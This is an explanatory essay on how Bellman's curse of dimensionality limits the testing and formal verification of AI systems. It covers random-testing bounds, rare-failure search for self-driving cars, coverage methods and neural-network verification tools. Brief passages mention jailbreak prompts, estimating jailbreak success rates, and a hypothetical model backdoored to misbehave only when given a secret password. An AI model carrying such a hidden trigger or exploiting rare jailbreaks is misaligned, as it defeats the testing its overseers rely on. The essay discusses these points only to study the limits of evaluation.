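# Bellman's curse of dimensionality as a limit on testing and verifying AI

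## Bellman's term and the argument against exhaustive testing of AI

The curse of dimensionality is the exponential growth in the number of points needed to cover a space, or in the work needed to solve a problem on it, as the dimension increases. The dimension is the number of variables that specify one state or input. Richard Bellman, an American mathematician at the RAND Corporation, a research body that advised the US Air Force, coined the phrase in 1957 for a difficulty in computing. *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026), a textbook, applies it more broadly to the many algorithmic approaches that become exponentially harder as the dimension grows. Modern AI systems accept inputs with thousands of variables, and writers on AI safety use the phrase to argue that nobody can test such a system on every input or prove that it will behave well on all of them.

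### A value for every state

Bellman met the difficulty in dynamic programming, a method he developed from about 1950 for problems that require a series of decisions. One early problem was how to divide bombers among the successive strikes of a campaign. A planner who fixes every strike in advance has to maximize over a great many variables at once and cannot react to losses along the way. John Danskin, in a 1959 review excerpted in MacTutor's *Richard Bellman's Books*, describes Bellman's alternative. At each strike, the planner asks only "What do I do now?" and answers by assuming that he will act optimally from the next strike onward. Bellman called this the principle of optimality, meaning that whatever the first decision is, the later ones must be the best available from the state it leads to.

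For example, a firm might have three trucks and serve town A, then B, then C. Its profit in each town depends on how many trucks it sends there.

| Trucks sent | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profit at A | 0 | 5 | 6 | 9 |
| Profit at B | 0 | 3 | 7 | 8 |
| Profit at C | 0 | 5 | 6 | 7 |

The state is the number of trucks left on reaching a town, and the calculation starts at the last town, C. The firm sends whatever remains there, so having zero, one, two or three trucks left is worth 0, 5, 6 or 7. At B with two trucks left, it can send none (0 now and 6 later), one (3 and 5) or both (7 and 0). Sending one is best, with a total of 8. Repeating this comparison for the other states gives values of 0, 5, 8 and 12 at B. At A, where the firm has all three trucks, sending zero, one, two or three gives totals of 12, 13, 11 and 9. The firm therefore sends one truck to A and, by the earlier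 calculations, one to B and one to C.

In this example, the firm could just as well have listed all ten ways of splitting the trucks. But with 20 trucks and ten towns there are 10,015,005 ways, while the backward calculation takes at most 2,310 additions. Dynamic programming therefore avoids one kind of explosive growth, the kind caused by adding more decisions. It can do this because the state remains a single number no matter how many towns there are.

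If the firm must also track drivers and fuel, the state consists of several numbers, and the table needs an entry for every combination of trucks, drivers and fuel, since the best decision may differ in each. With N variables that can each take M values, the table has M^N entries, because each added variable multiplies the number of entries by M. At 100 values per variable, two variables need 10,000 entries and five need ten billion. Bellman (1957), in *Multi-Dimensional Maximization and Dynamic Programming*, explained the allocation method for one resource and warned that problems with functions of two or more variables are "very much more complicated".

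Two years later, in *Functional Approximations and Dynamic Programming*, Bellman and Dreyfus described the limit in terms of the computers of the day. The algorithm was extremely efficient with one variable and feasible with two, but with three or more, the routine method ran out of fast memory. Just 100 values for each of three variables required a table of a million entries, which was more than their machines could hold. Computers can now easily store a million numbers, but the growth has not changed. At 100 values per variable, ten thousand times as much memory makes room for only two more variables.

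The phrase comes from the preface to Bellman's book *Dynamic Programming* (1957). According to Gorban, Makarov and Tyukin (2020), in *High-Dimensional Brain in a High-Dimensional World*, Bellman used it there as a heading for the computational difficulties of optimizing over many variables. He then reconsidered the problem as a "practical man" and concluded that the difficulty of high dimension "arises from a demand for too much information". Bellman's *Adaptive Control Processes* (1961) has a separate section on the curse in its chapter on computation.

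### Coefficients in place of a table

A table must hold a separate number for every state, including states that no sensible plan would ever reach. Bellman and Dreyfus proposed to avoid storing the table by writing the value function (the rule that gives each state its value) as a sum of Legendre polynomials, a standard family of polynomials on the interval from −1 to 1. The computer stored only the coefficients of the sum and calculated values from them as needed.

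Each coefficient is an integral involving the function, and the straightforward way to compute an integral is to tabulate the function on a fine grid, which would require the table again. They avoided this with a quadrature formula, which computes the integral from the function's values at a few carefully chosen points and is exact for polynomials up to a certain degree. Their purpose was to trade computing time, "which is expensive", for memory, "which does not exist".

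For five variables, they compare storing 10^10 grid values with storing 252 coefficients, if polynomials of degree five are good enough, or 3,003 for degree ten. These figures measure storage and do not show that a polynomial of degree ten fits any given function of five variables. The paper's one numerical test had a single variable. In that test the two methods agreed well, giving 8.666 and 8.67 at one end of the interval and 1.782 and 1.77 at the other. Computing time also still grows exponentially with the number of variables. If the quadrature takes ten points along each variable, five variables take 100,000 points, which is far below ten billion, but each further variable multiplies the total by ten.

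The remedy relies on structure in the function. Tabulating a function requires no assumption about how its values at different points are related, which suits an arbitrary function but wastes effort on a smooth one. *Polynomial approximation* (Bellman, Kalaba and Kotkin, 1963) extended the technique to allocation processes, which include the truck problem. Bellman had already drawn the same contrast for the search for a maximum. He wrote that if a function has no special properties, no procedure beats examining equally spaced points. If the function is concave, so that it rises to one peak and then falls, comparing two points rules out part of the range, and about 20 evaluations will find the highest of 10,000 points.

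*From Reinforcement Learning to Optimal Control* (2019) goes further and attributes the curse "purely" to the use of lookup tables. That seems too strong, because for some classes of function no representation helps, and this can be proved in a few lines.

### The worst-case definition

A function is Lipschitz if its value cannot change faster than some fixed rate. Here the rate is 1 and the distance between two points is the largest difference in any one coordinate, so the values at two points a distance t apart differ by at most t. The task is to approximate every such function on a d-dimensional cube of side 1, to within an error e, from samples of its values.

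One way is to cut the cube into small cubes of side 2e, sample the centre of each, and use that value throughout the small cube. No point is farther than e from its centre, so the error is at most e. This takes (1/2e)^d samples. With fewer, the small cubes around the sampled points have too little total volume to fill the large one, so some point p lies farther than e from every sample. The distance to the nearest sample is a Lipschitz function, and so is its negative. Both are zero at every sample, so any method that works from the samples must return the same answer for both. At p the two functions differ by more than 2e, so the answer is wrong by more than e for at least one of them.

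So the number of samples required for error e in d variables is on the order of (1/e)^d, whether the method stores a table, a polynomial or a neural network. With an error of 0.05, three variables require 1,000 samples and twenty require 10^20.

Rust, Traub and Woźniakowski (2002), in *Is There a Curse of Dimensionality for Contraction Fixed Points*, state the modern definition of the curse. The complexity of a problem is the least computation with which a deterministic algorithm can reach error e on even the worst member of a stated class. The problem suffers from the curse if its complexity grows exponentially with the dimension d. They credit Chow and Tsitsiklis (1989) with proving that Bellman's equation, which dynamic programming solves, suffers from the curse when the class includes all Lipschitz functions with a common bound.

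The definition refers to the worst member of a class of functions, and Rust and colleagues describe two ways to avoid the curse. The first is to allow randomness. The average of a function at n random points approaches its true average at a rate of 1/√n, whatever the number of variables, but this guarantee is weaker because it covers the expected error and not the worst one. The second is to narrow the class to functions for which most of the variables matter less and less. They give each variable a weight that measures how much it matters, and show that under suitable conditions on the weights the number of function evaluations stays below C(1/e)^p, where neither C nor p depends on d. In an example from asset pricing, p is close to 1. Their interest was practical, and they mention a model of a steel wholesaler with more than 2,000 products, each with a price and a stock level, and so at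 least 4,000 variables. A table that allowed only two values for each variable would have about 10^1204 entries.

Smoothness can have a similar effect. *Introduction to Machine Learning* (2024) gives a worst-case sample size for estimating a probability density from data of order (1/e)^(1 + d/2r), where e is the accuracy, d is the number of variables, and r rises with the number of derivatives the density has. With 20 variables and an accuracy of 0.01, r = 1 gives 10^22 samples and r = 10 gives 10^4, constants aside. The curse is a property of a class of problems, so saying that a system "has" it because it has many variables is incomplete without naming the class.

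### Testing, coverage and proof

Testing a system means running it on chosen inputs and comparing what it does with a specification, a precise statement of what it must or must not do. The inputs come from the input space, the set of everything the system can receive. A system that acts over time, such as a car, also has a state space, the set of all situations it can be in. A neural network also has a parameter space, the set of all possible settings of its weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts.

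Exhaustive testing runs the system on every possible input or situation. This is feasible for small systems, such as a controller with eight on-off switches, which has 256 possible inputs. It is impractical even for some simple programs that don't use neural networks. A program that adds two 32-bit numbers has about 1.8 × 10^19 possible inputs, and testing them all at a billion per second would take about 585 years.

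Testers can seldom run every possible case, so they report coverage, the share of some defined set of cases that their tests have exercised. A coverage figure is hard to interpret unless the tester states which set it refers to. For example, ten on-off settings have 1,024 combinations, but six well-chosen tests can exercise every combination of values for every pair of settings. Those six tests cover 100% of the pairwise combinations and 0.6% of the full combinations.

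Formal verification is a mathematical proof, made without sampling, that a system meets its specification for every input in a stated set. This is a worst-case claim because it covers every input in that set. An average-case claim instead gives the rate of failure over inputs drawn from some distribution, such as the deployment distribution, which is how often each situation arises when the system is in use.

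### The argument

The argument against testing and verifying AI is often just that there are too many inputs for anyone to show that the system is safe. This argument is not valid as stated, and a full version needs four premises.

1. The number of cases grows exponentially with the dimension.
2. To be safe, a system must meet its specification in every case.
3. A result in one case gives no information about the untested ones.
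4. The only way to establish a claim about all cases is to go through them.

Together, these premises imply that no feasible amount of work can show a high-dimensional system to be safe, but the conclusion does not follow if any of the last three is dropped. If safety requires only a low failure rate, testers do not need to check every case. If nearby inputs lead to similar behaviour, a test covers more than the input it ran on. And a proof might settle a claim about all cases without running any of them, even if the result of one test gave no information about other cases.

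Premise 3 is stronger than anything in the mathematics of the curse. The count of (1/e)^d holds for Lipschitz functions, where a finite number of samples is enough because each sample gives information about its neighbours. When Rust and colleagues drop the Lipschitz condition and admit every bounded continuous function, no finite number of samples can guarantee a small error in any dimension. The curse, as a theorem about approximation, therefore assumes that cases are related to some extent, so a writer who holds that they are wholly unrelated is relying only on the number of possible inputs.

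Writers who worry about dimension rely on different premises. Sanjit Seshia, Dorsa Sadigh and Shankar Sastry, who set out a programme for verified AI in 2016, list high-dimensional input and parameter spaces among its obstacles. They accept that the number of cases grows with dimension, but they propose formal methods in response, so they cannot hold that checking each case is the only way to verify a system. He et al. (2025) consider it impractical to guarantee safety in every scenario for AI systems that act in the physical world, so they seek a bound on the probability of failure instead. Yao's *The Alignment Trap* (2025) comes closest to the whole argument, with its claim that verifying safety takes exponential time once a system is expressive enough. That claim depends on requiring safety in every case. It is also a worst-case result, so applying it to the networks people actually build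 requires assuming that they have no structure that would shorten the check.

Language models show how quickly the number of cases grows. A model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, from a fixed vocabulary. If the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, there are (10^5)^100 = 10^500 possible prompts of 100 tokens. A machine that checked 10^18 prompts a second for the age of the universe, about 4 × 10^17 seconds, would check roughly 4 × 10^35. The longest prompts it could check exhaustively would be seven tokens long. A machine a million times faster would extend that limit to eight tokens.

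Nearly all of these prompts are gibberish, but exhaustive testing would be impossible even if we excluded them. If only ten tokens were plausible at each position, there would still be 10^100 prompts to test.

Premise 1 is arithmetic, and nobody disputes it. It rules out running a model on every prompt, but a problem that is hopeless by one method may be easy by another. Bellman gave an example from outside dynamic programming in 1957. Cramer's rule gives an exact formula for the solution of a hundred linear equations in a hundred unknowns, but expanding the determinants in the usual way produces 100! terms, or about 10^158, and Bellman called the formula "totally useless for computational purposes". Elimination, which removes one unknown at a time, solves the same equations in around a third of a million multiplications. Whether some comparable method could establish the safety of an AI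 system depends on the other three premises, which are disputed.

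## What a limited number of tests can show

Under Premise 2, a safe system must meet its specification in every case. Engineers usually require only that a bridge or an aircraft engine fail no more often than a stated rate. Random testing can support a claim that a system meets such a limit, and the number of tests needed does not depend on the number of possible inputs.

### The 3/n bound

Suppose a system fails in a fraction p of the situations it encounters in use, and testers draw n situations independently from the deployment distribution. The system passes all n tests with probability (1 − p)^n. When p is small, this is close to e^(−pn), which falls to 0.05 when pn reaches about 3. If the failure rate were above 3/n, the system would therefore have less than a 5% chance of passing every test. Testers who see no failures can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 3/n.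 The limit rises to about 4.7/n with one failure and about 6.3/n with two.

This calculation does not depend on the dimension. Three thousand tests without a failure put the failure rate below one in a thousand, whether the system is a controller with 256 possible inputs or a language model with 10^500 possible prompts. Opinion polls rely on the same fact. A sample of a thousand voters is about as informative in a country of 300 million as in one of three million.

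In 1997, John Rust proved that random sampling also breaks the curse for a class of problems in dynamic programming, Bellman's own field. In these problems, the planner chooses from a finite list of actions, and the probabilities of the next state vary smoothly enough. Rust's algorithm computes values at randomly drawn states, and the computation needed to reach a given expected error grows only polynomially with the number of variables.

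Testers usually need to check more than one specification. If they check a million on one shared sample and divide the 5% risk of error equally among them, the number of clean tests needed for a target rate p rises only from 3/p for one specification to about 17/p. Blohm (2025), in *Probabilistic Verification of Black-Box Systems*, extends this to infinite classes of specifications, such as a rule with an adjustable threshold. The required sample size depends on the complexity of the class, not on the system or its inputs. Dimension can still matter, because specifications with more adjustable parameters usually form a more complex class.

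### From dimension to rarity

*Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2025) gives acceptable failure rates for three kinds of embodied AI, which controls a physical machine. The 3/n bound converts each rate into the number of failure-free tests needed to demonstrate it.

| System | Acceptable failure rate | Clean tests needed |
|---|---|---|
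| Robot that handles items | 10^-4 per item | 30,000 |
| Self-driving car | 5 × 10^-7 | 6 million |
| Aircraft | 10^-9 per flight hour | 3 billion |

The figure for cars is a crash rate that half the respondents in a survey would accept. It is given "per population", which doesn't specify what would count as one test. Three billion flight hours is about 340,000 years of flying.

The obstacle is now rarity, which He and colleagues treat as a curse separate from that of dimensionality. The curse of rarity is that nearly all the data from a reliable system show no failures, so they contain little information about them. Either curse can occur without the other. Predicting a protein's structure involves many variables, but deep learning works because informative examples are plentiful. Offshore platforms seldom fail, but engineers can analyse their behaviour mathematically. Self-driving cars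 are subject to both curses, because their failures are rare and their environment is high-dimensional.

He and colleagues distinguish three claims a developer might make about safety. Empirical evaluation estimates the failure rate from many tests, usually in a simulator. Provable deterministic safety means a proof that no scenario leads to a failure, which is what premise 2 demands. Provable probabilistic safety, which they favour, means a proof that the failure rate in real use is below a chosen threshold. They argue that deterministic proofs for complex systems require too much computation or depend on assumptions so cautious that the result is of little use. Simulation is feasible but can understate the risk, because the simulated car and traffic do not quite match the real ones.

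Their proposed proof adds up four quantities: the failure rate in the simulator, the sampling error, the error from differences between the simulated and real system, and the error from differences between the simulated and real surroundings. If the total is below the threshold, so is the real failure rate. More tests reduce only the sampling error. Suppose real cars meet some odd road layout once in a million trips and always crash there, and the simulator leaves it out. That omission alone adds 10^-6 to the total, which is twice the threshold for cars if one test is one trip, and a billion simulated trips would not reveal it. He and colleagues suggest ways to estimate the differences between simulation and reality but describe the task as hard, so their proposal is a research programme and not yet a method for certifying a car.

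Formal verification, one part of the programme, would reduce the number of tests needed. If it shows that a system is safe in a region containing 99% of the situations the system meets, testing can be confined to the remaining 1%. If n tests there produce no failures, the overall failure rate is at most 0.01 × 3/n, so reaching the threshold for cars would take 60,000 tests instead of 6 million.

A low failure rate is not enough if a single failure would be intolerable. To be 95% confident that a system will average less than one failure in its next N uses, testers need to run 3N tests without a failure. For failures that must never happen, something close to premise 2 still holds, and random testing cannot satisfy it.

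### What the bound assumes

The bound holds if testers draw from the true deployment distribution, the tests are independent, someone recognises every failure, the system does not change afterwards, and nobody is searching for failures. All five conditions are hard to meet for general-purpose AI.

The developers of a language model do not know in advance what people will ask it. If requests that cause failures are ten times as common in use as in the tests, the true failure rate can be ten times the calculated limit. If the tests omit such requests altogether, they put no limit on the true failure rate. It is also easy to run tests that are not independent. Ten thousand rewordings of a hundred questions may provide little more information than a hundred tests. When an AI agent spends hours on a task with hundreds of steps, the whole task counts as one test, because each step depends on the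 ones before.

If graders miss half of all failures at random, the limit doubles to 6/n. If they miss a whole kind of failure, such as bad advice that looks sound, a run with no recorded failures is no evidence about that kind. Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues (*Beyond Component Testing*, 2026) reviewed 262 papers on validating agents. They point out that goals such as "escalate appropriately" are partial and depend on context, whereas traditional software tests check explicit properties of inputs and outputs. An agent's behaviour can also drift as its memory and tools change, and only 14 of the 262 papers dealt mainly with how long a test result stays valid. He and colleagues see no alternative to repeating the proof after every update to the system itself.

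Developers can partly fix this by sampling real traffic after release and grading it carefully. Attackers are a harder problem because they do not choose prompts at random. If one prompt in a billion makes a model reveal something dangerous, ordinary users will rarely send it, but an attacker who finds it can use it every time and publish it, so the failure rate measured before the attack no longer applies.

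### Finding rare failures faster

In a simulator, testers can make dangerous situations more common and correct for this afterwards, a method called importance sampling. If they make cut-ins by other cars 1,000 times as likely as on real roads, they count each resulting crash as a thousandth of a crash. The hard part is knowing which events to make more common, since a crash usually follows from a sequence of them.

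Shuo Feng and colleagues, in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (2023), trained the surrounding traffic to create such sequences. Reinforcement learning, which improves behaviour by trial and reward, is slow when almost every moment of driving is uneventful, so they removed the uneventful moments from the training data and joined up the critical ones. Testing with the trained traffic was 1,000 to 100,000 times as fast as with ordinary traffic.

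In *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems*, Wang, Schlichting and colleagues (2025) studied a simulated crossroads with two cars. The car under test observes the other's relative position and velocity through a noisy sensor. Each run has 23 observations of four quantities, so the noise has 92 variables. They first ran random simulations for three weeks on a computer cluster. With the second car starting from the southern road, 707 million runs produced 1,028 collisions, a rate of 1.45 per million. They then trained a diffusion model, the kind of network behind many image generators, to produce sensor noise that leads to collisions. In each round, the model learned from the attempts that had come closest to a collision. After 16 hours of training on one graphics card, 21% of its attempts for the southern road ended in a collision.

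The gain was much smaller for the northern road, where 0.5% of the model's attempts ended in a collision, compared with 0.08% of the random runs. The researchers also scored, from 0 to 1, how much of the true variety of collisions the model reproduced, and the scores for the four roads ranged from 0.43 to 0.90. They could calculate these scores only because they had the random simulations for comparison. A team testing a new car without hundreds of millions of runs would find some failures but would not know how many kinds it had missed.

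Subset simulation, a method from structural engineering, estimates the probability of a rare event in steps. An event with a probability of 10^-5 can be split into five steps, each closer to failure than the last and each with a probability of one in ten. Testers estimate these probabilities in turn, drawing new samples from the cases that reached the previous step. *SCARCE* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) puts the total at about 100,000 samples. Plain sampling would take about 10 million to estimate the same rate to within 10%, because that precision requires around a hundred observed failures.

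The method needs a score for how close each case is to failure, which experts normally design by hand. SCARCE instead calculates it from a neural network's internal representations, using examples of known failures and normal cases. The researchers applied it to jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a language model to break its safety rules. They assumed that a certain share of users were attackers and estimated how often jailbreaks would succeed across all users, using the internal states of Llama Guard 3, a model Meta built to classify unsafe text. Their estimates differed from reference probabilities by 2.6% on average. But the references were themselves uncertain by about 28% either way, so the estimates could be further than 2.6% from the true rates. The result also depends on the assumed share of attackers, and the researchers had to recalibrate the method for a second style of attack.

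Staged searches rely on near misses. They would make no progress on a model trained to misbehave only when the prompt contains a secret password, if no prompt without the password looked closer to failure than any other. In driving, outcomes change more gradually from one situation to the next, though less gradually than many test methods assume. Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2025), in *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, checked eight open autopilots for two properties. A car that passes a hard test should pass easier versions of it, and a car that completes a manoeuvre should also complete it when it starts partway through. Most of the eight did not satisfy these properties.

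### Covering combinations of conditions

Random tests seldom reach unusual combinations of conditions, so testers also choose cases deliberately. One hundred yes-or-no conditions produce 2^100 cases, or about 10^30, but ten well-chosen tests can include every combination of values for every pair of conditions.

Ten tests can cover all four combinations of yes and no for every pair among 100 yes-or-no conditions. In the first test, every condition is no. Across the other nine, each condition has its own pattern of five yeses and four noes. There are 126 such patterns, which is enough for 100 conditions. Any two conditions are both no in the first test. They are both yes in at least one other test, because two sets of five tests chosen from nine must overlap. Since their patterns differ but contain the same number of yeses, each condition is also yes in some test where the other is no.

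Twelve tests are enough to cover every pair of values among 462 yes-or-no conditions. But the number of tests needed grows exponentially with the size of the combinations testers want to cover. Covering every combination of six yes-or-no conditions takes at least 64 tests, or at least a million if each condition has ten values.

How much a limited number of tests can show depends on how many conditions it takes to trigger a fault. In 2004, Richard Kuhn, Dolores Wallace and Albert Gallo examined fault reports from medical devices, a web browser, a web server and a NASA database. One or two conditions were enough to trigger 70% to 97% of the faults, depending on the system, and no fault needed more than six.

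There seems to be no comparable count for neural networks, and there is reason to expect a different result. Programmers write conventional software as a series of decisions that usually depend on a few conditions each. The aviation software standard DO-178C uses this structure by requiring tests of the conditions that contribute to each decision. Tambon, Laberge and colleagues (2021), in *How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems*, explain that such standards do not fit machine learning, where training on data, not a programmer, produces the rules. A network that classifies images combines thousands of pixels at once, and an adversarial example can alter nearly all of them slightly. Faults might still involve few conditions if testers describe the scene in broader terms, such as rain, darkness and glare, but this is conjecture.

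### Coverage rules in aviation

In its guidance, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency asks applicants to show that their tests cover a system's whole operational design domain, the set of conditions in which it is approved to operate. Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026) try to quantify this requirement in *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems*. Their example is VerticalCAS, a system under development that advises pilots how to change their vertical speed to avoid another aircraft. They divide relative altitude into 100 intervals, each aircraft's vertical speed into 32 and the time until closest approach into 60. With nine possible values for the previous advisory, this gives 55,296,000 combinations.

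They then reduce the set to 192,000 combinations by assuming that the other aircraft flies level and ignoring the previous advisory. Aircraft 1,500 feet apart vertically cannot come into conflict within ten seconds if the gap closes at no more than 3,200 feet a minute. Removing such states, along with those in which the aircraft are already moving apart, leaves 76,416 combinations. The team had nearly two million data points from earlier work, but these covered only 2,001 of the remaining combinations, or 2.62%.

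Most of the reduction comes from simplifying the problem. The other aircraft's vertical speed and the previous advisory account for a factor of 288, and both can affect what the system advises. Leaving out aircraft that are moving apart also means never testing whether a wrong advisory would turn them back towards each other. Stefani and colleagues call coverage "necessary but not sufficient", since a single data point counts as covering a combination even if the system behaved badly there. Engineers do gain a list of 74,415 untested combinations they can use to build new tests. Random sampling might take a very long time to reach many of them.

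### Waymo's crash record and the freeway ban

Waymo's driverless taxis show what a measured failure rate can establish. Loupia's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* (2026) reports, from the company's figures, that they had 841 fewer injury crashes over 271 million miles than human drivers would have had. Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026) quotes Waymo's figure of an 82% reduction, which implies about 185 crashes instead of about 1,026. An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, covering about 50 million miles, found 1.28 crashes per million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026).

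The advantage varies by city. ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026) reports that the institute found 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix, 71% fewer in Los Angeles and 35% fewer in San Francisco. If Waymo shifted more of its driving to San Francisco, its average advantage could shrink without any change in the software.

Deaths are rarer than injuries, so the evidence about them is weaker. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND calculated in 2016 that driverless cars would have to travel 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their fatality rate was below the human rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. This is the 3/n bound, with each mile counted as a test. Waymo's cars have now driven about that far, but their software changed during that time.

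In November 2026 California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways as an "imminent hazard". Several had entered a construction closure, and one had tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide, according to *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026). The company says the incidents caused no collisions or injuries, so they do not appear in its injury-crash rate. Even if they had caused crashes, the rate would hardly have changed. If one mile in 100,000 runs through a freeway closure, 271 million miles include only 2,710 such miles. The rate averages over all the driving the cars have done, but the regulators were judging one uncommon condition. The regulators narrowed the operational design domain, and the cars continued to carry passengers on city streets.

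## Whether a formal proof avoids checking every case

Premise 4 is that the only way to establish a claim about all cases is to check each one. A simple counterexample from arithmetic is that n² + n is even for every whole number n, because it equals n(n + 1) and one of two neighbouring numbers must be even. This argument covers infinitely many numbers without examining any of them. Proofs about neural networks can work in the same way, though the computation they require can still grow exponentially.

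### Intervals through a small network

For example, a network might have two inputs, x and y, each ranging from −1 to 1, and two ReLU units, each of which outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. The first unit receives x + y, the second receives x − y, and the network outputs the sum of their outputs. The specification is that this sum never exceeds some limit.

Interval propagation runs the whole square of inputs through the network at once, keeping only the lowest and highest value each quantity could take. Both x + y and x − y lie between −2 and 2, so each unit outputs something between 0 and 2, and the network outputs something between 0 and 4. If the limit is 4, this proves that the output stays within it at every point of the square. The calculation takes about twice as much arithmetic as running the network once, even with 3,000 inputs.

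The output's real maximum is 2. The interval bound is loose because it assumes both units can reach 2 at once, although the first reaches 2 only when y = 1 and the second only when y = −1. Verifiers can tighten the bound by bounding each unit with a formula in x and y. For an input z between −2 and 2, a ReLU unit's output is never above the line z/2 + 1. Adding the lines for the two units gives (x + y)/2 + 1 + (x − y)/2 + 1. The y terms cancel, leaving x + 2, so the bound falls to 3.

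### Where the exponential growth returns

To prove that the output never exceeds 2, the verifier splits the problem into cases according to which units are on, each covering infinitely many inputs. If the first unit is off, the output comes from the second unit alone, so it is at most 2. If the first is on and the second is off, the output is x + y, which is at most 2. If both are on, the output is (x + y) + (x − y) = 2x, which is also at most 2.

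A verifier doesn't need to split a unit into on and off cases if the unit's input keeps the same sign throughout the region. If k units remain undecided, they can produce 2^k cases. The small network has four combinations, but three cases were enough because a rough bound settled both combinations with the first unit off. Most exact verifiers use this shortcut, called branch and bound. They split one unit, recompute the bounds and drop any branch that the bounds settle. In the worst case they drop almost no branches, so 300 undecided units lead to 2^300 cases, or about 10^90.

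A verifier can also split the input region. Halving both sides of the square gives four smaller squares, and plain intervals then show that the output is at most 3 on each. But halving every side of a region with d inputs gives 2^d boxes, the same exponential growth as in Bellman's grid, so splitting works best for networks with few inputs.

### What the hardness theorems cover

Guy Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. The problem is to decide whether any input in a given set leads to a forbidden output, where linear inequalities define both the set and the forbidden outputs. A proposed counterexample is easy to check by running the network on it. But an algorithm that could quickly decide, for every network, whether a counterexample exists would also quickly solve thousands of other problems for which nobody has a fast method. The proof turns any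 logical formula of a certain type into a network that can reach a forbidden output exactly when some assignment of true and false to the formula's variables satisfies it.

Longer formulas lead to networks with more inputs, so this theorem does not rule out a fast method for networks with few inputs. Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025) study that case in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*. A ReLU network divides its input space into regions and is linear on each, so a verifier can check the regions one by one. With one hidden layer of 100 units, there are at most about 79 million regions for five inputs and about 19 trillion for ten. Both figures are far below 2^100 (about 10^30), the number of ways to set 100 units on or off.

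For a network with d inputs, ℓ layers and at most n units in each hidden layer, the number of regions grows no faster than n^((ℓ−1)d). Froese and colleagues prove that, for the hardest networks, essentially no method beats checking every region, even to decide only whether the output is ever positive. The result assumes the exponential time hypothesis, a widely believed conjecture that the logic problem 3-SAT takes exponential time in the worst case. They prove the result by encoding a search for k mutually connected points in a graph as a network whose number of inputs grows only in proportion to k. The worst-case running time must therefore have the dimension in its exponent, as Bellman's count of table entries does.

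Froese and colleagues also prove that deep networks are hard to verify even with a single input variable, so dimension is not the only source of difficulty. Each layer can fold the line of inputs in two, which means 30 layers can produce a function with about a billion straight pieces.

All these theorems concern the hardest networks in a class, so there could still be a fast proof for every network that anyone has trained. The hardness proofs use networks whose weights were chosen to encode a puzzle, whereas weights learned from photographs or flight data are not chosen for that purpose. Even such puzzles can often be solved in practice. Chip designers routinely solve satisfiability problems with very many variables, although satisfiability is also NP-complete. Developers can also make verification easier by penalising loose interval bounds during training. But a trained network might still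 be as hard to verify as the worst case, and the only way to find out is by trying to verify it.

### The networks in VNN-COMP 2026

Researchers try this every year at a competition for verification tools. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the latest one, which had 13 tools and 3,618 tasks. Each task consists of a network, a property and a time limit. A tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample, gets nothing if it runs out of time, and loses 150 points for a wrong answer.

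| Network | Parameters | Inputs | Property to prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, an image classifier | 138 million | 150,528 | Small changes to chosen pixels do not change the label |
| Generators of road images | Up to 68 million | 5 | The car in the image is at the requested distance |
| Power-grid planners | 4,000 to 680,000 | 22 to 402 | Planned power flows break physical limits by no more than a tolerance |
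| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | Shifting every pixel by up to 1/255 does not change the label |
| ACAS Xu, for avoiding aircraft collisions | 13,000 | 5 | The advice is acceptable throughout a stated set of encounters |
| Drone controller | 275 | 6 | The drone settles back to its target state |

Formal verification can be much easier in practice than in the worst case. Each network in the ACAS Xu benchmark has 300 ReLU units, which could produce up to 2^300 cases, but in earlier years the leading tools settled nearly all of the 186 tasks within about two minutes each.

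The largest network that Ladner and colleagues list is VGG-16, from 2014. It is about the size of the smallest version of GPT-2, a 2019 language model, while today's large open-weight language models have hundreds of billions of parameters or more. The transformers, which share their basic design with language models, have only two or three layers and classify about 60% of images correctly. The researchers who proposed them shrank them because transformers are hard to verify. They also removed images that a basic method could easily prove safe and images for which an attack found a counterexample. The remaining images are harder than a random sample, so a tool's success rate on them understates how often verification works on these small networks.

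A single proof about one of these transformers covers far more images than testing could. Each image has 3,072 colour values with 256 levels each, and the proof allows every value to move one level up or down, so it covers up to 3^3072 images, or about 10^1465. But the whole input space contains about 10^7398 images, so covering it would take at least 10^5932 such proofs. Most of those images are noise, and a proof about the realistic ones would be enough, but nobody has a formula for that set. The road-image tasks avoid this problem by using a second network to generate the pictures from five numbers, one for the car's distance and four for the surroundings. The proof then covers every image the generator can make from a range of those numbers, though a real camera may produce others.

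Some tools also give weaker guarantees for large networks. NNV, from Vanderbilt University, includes a statistical method that handles larger networks and inputs but gives only probabilistic guarantees. Many proofs assume exact arithmetic, but computers round, so a network that has been proved safe might cross the limit slightly when it runs. Ladner and colleagues classify a counterexample separately if it breaks the specification only when they allow an output error of 0.0001.

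### Bellman's grid in control

Most VNN-COMP tasks concern a network's output for a single input. A controller, however, acts repeatedly, and each action changes the next input. In their report on a companion competition, ARCH-COMP 2026, Sasaki and colleagues call properties of a single output open-loop and properties of the repeated process closed-loop. One way to prove a closed-loop property is Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, which is dynamic programming applied to safety.

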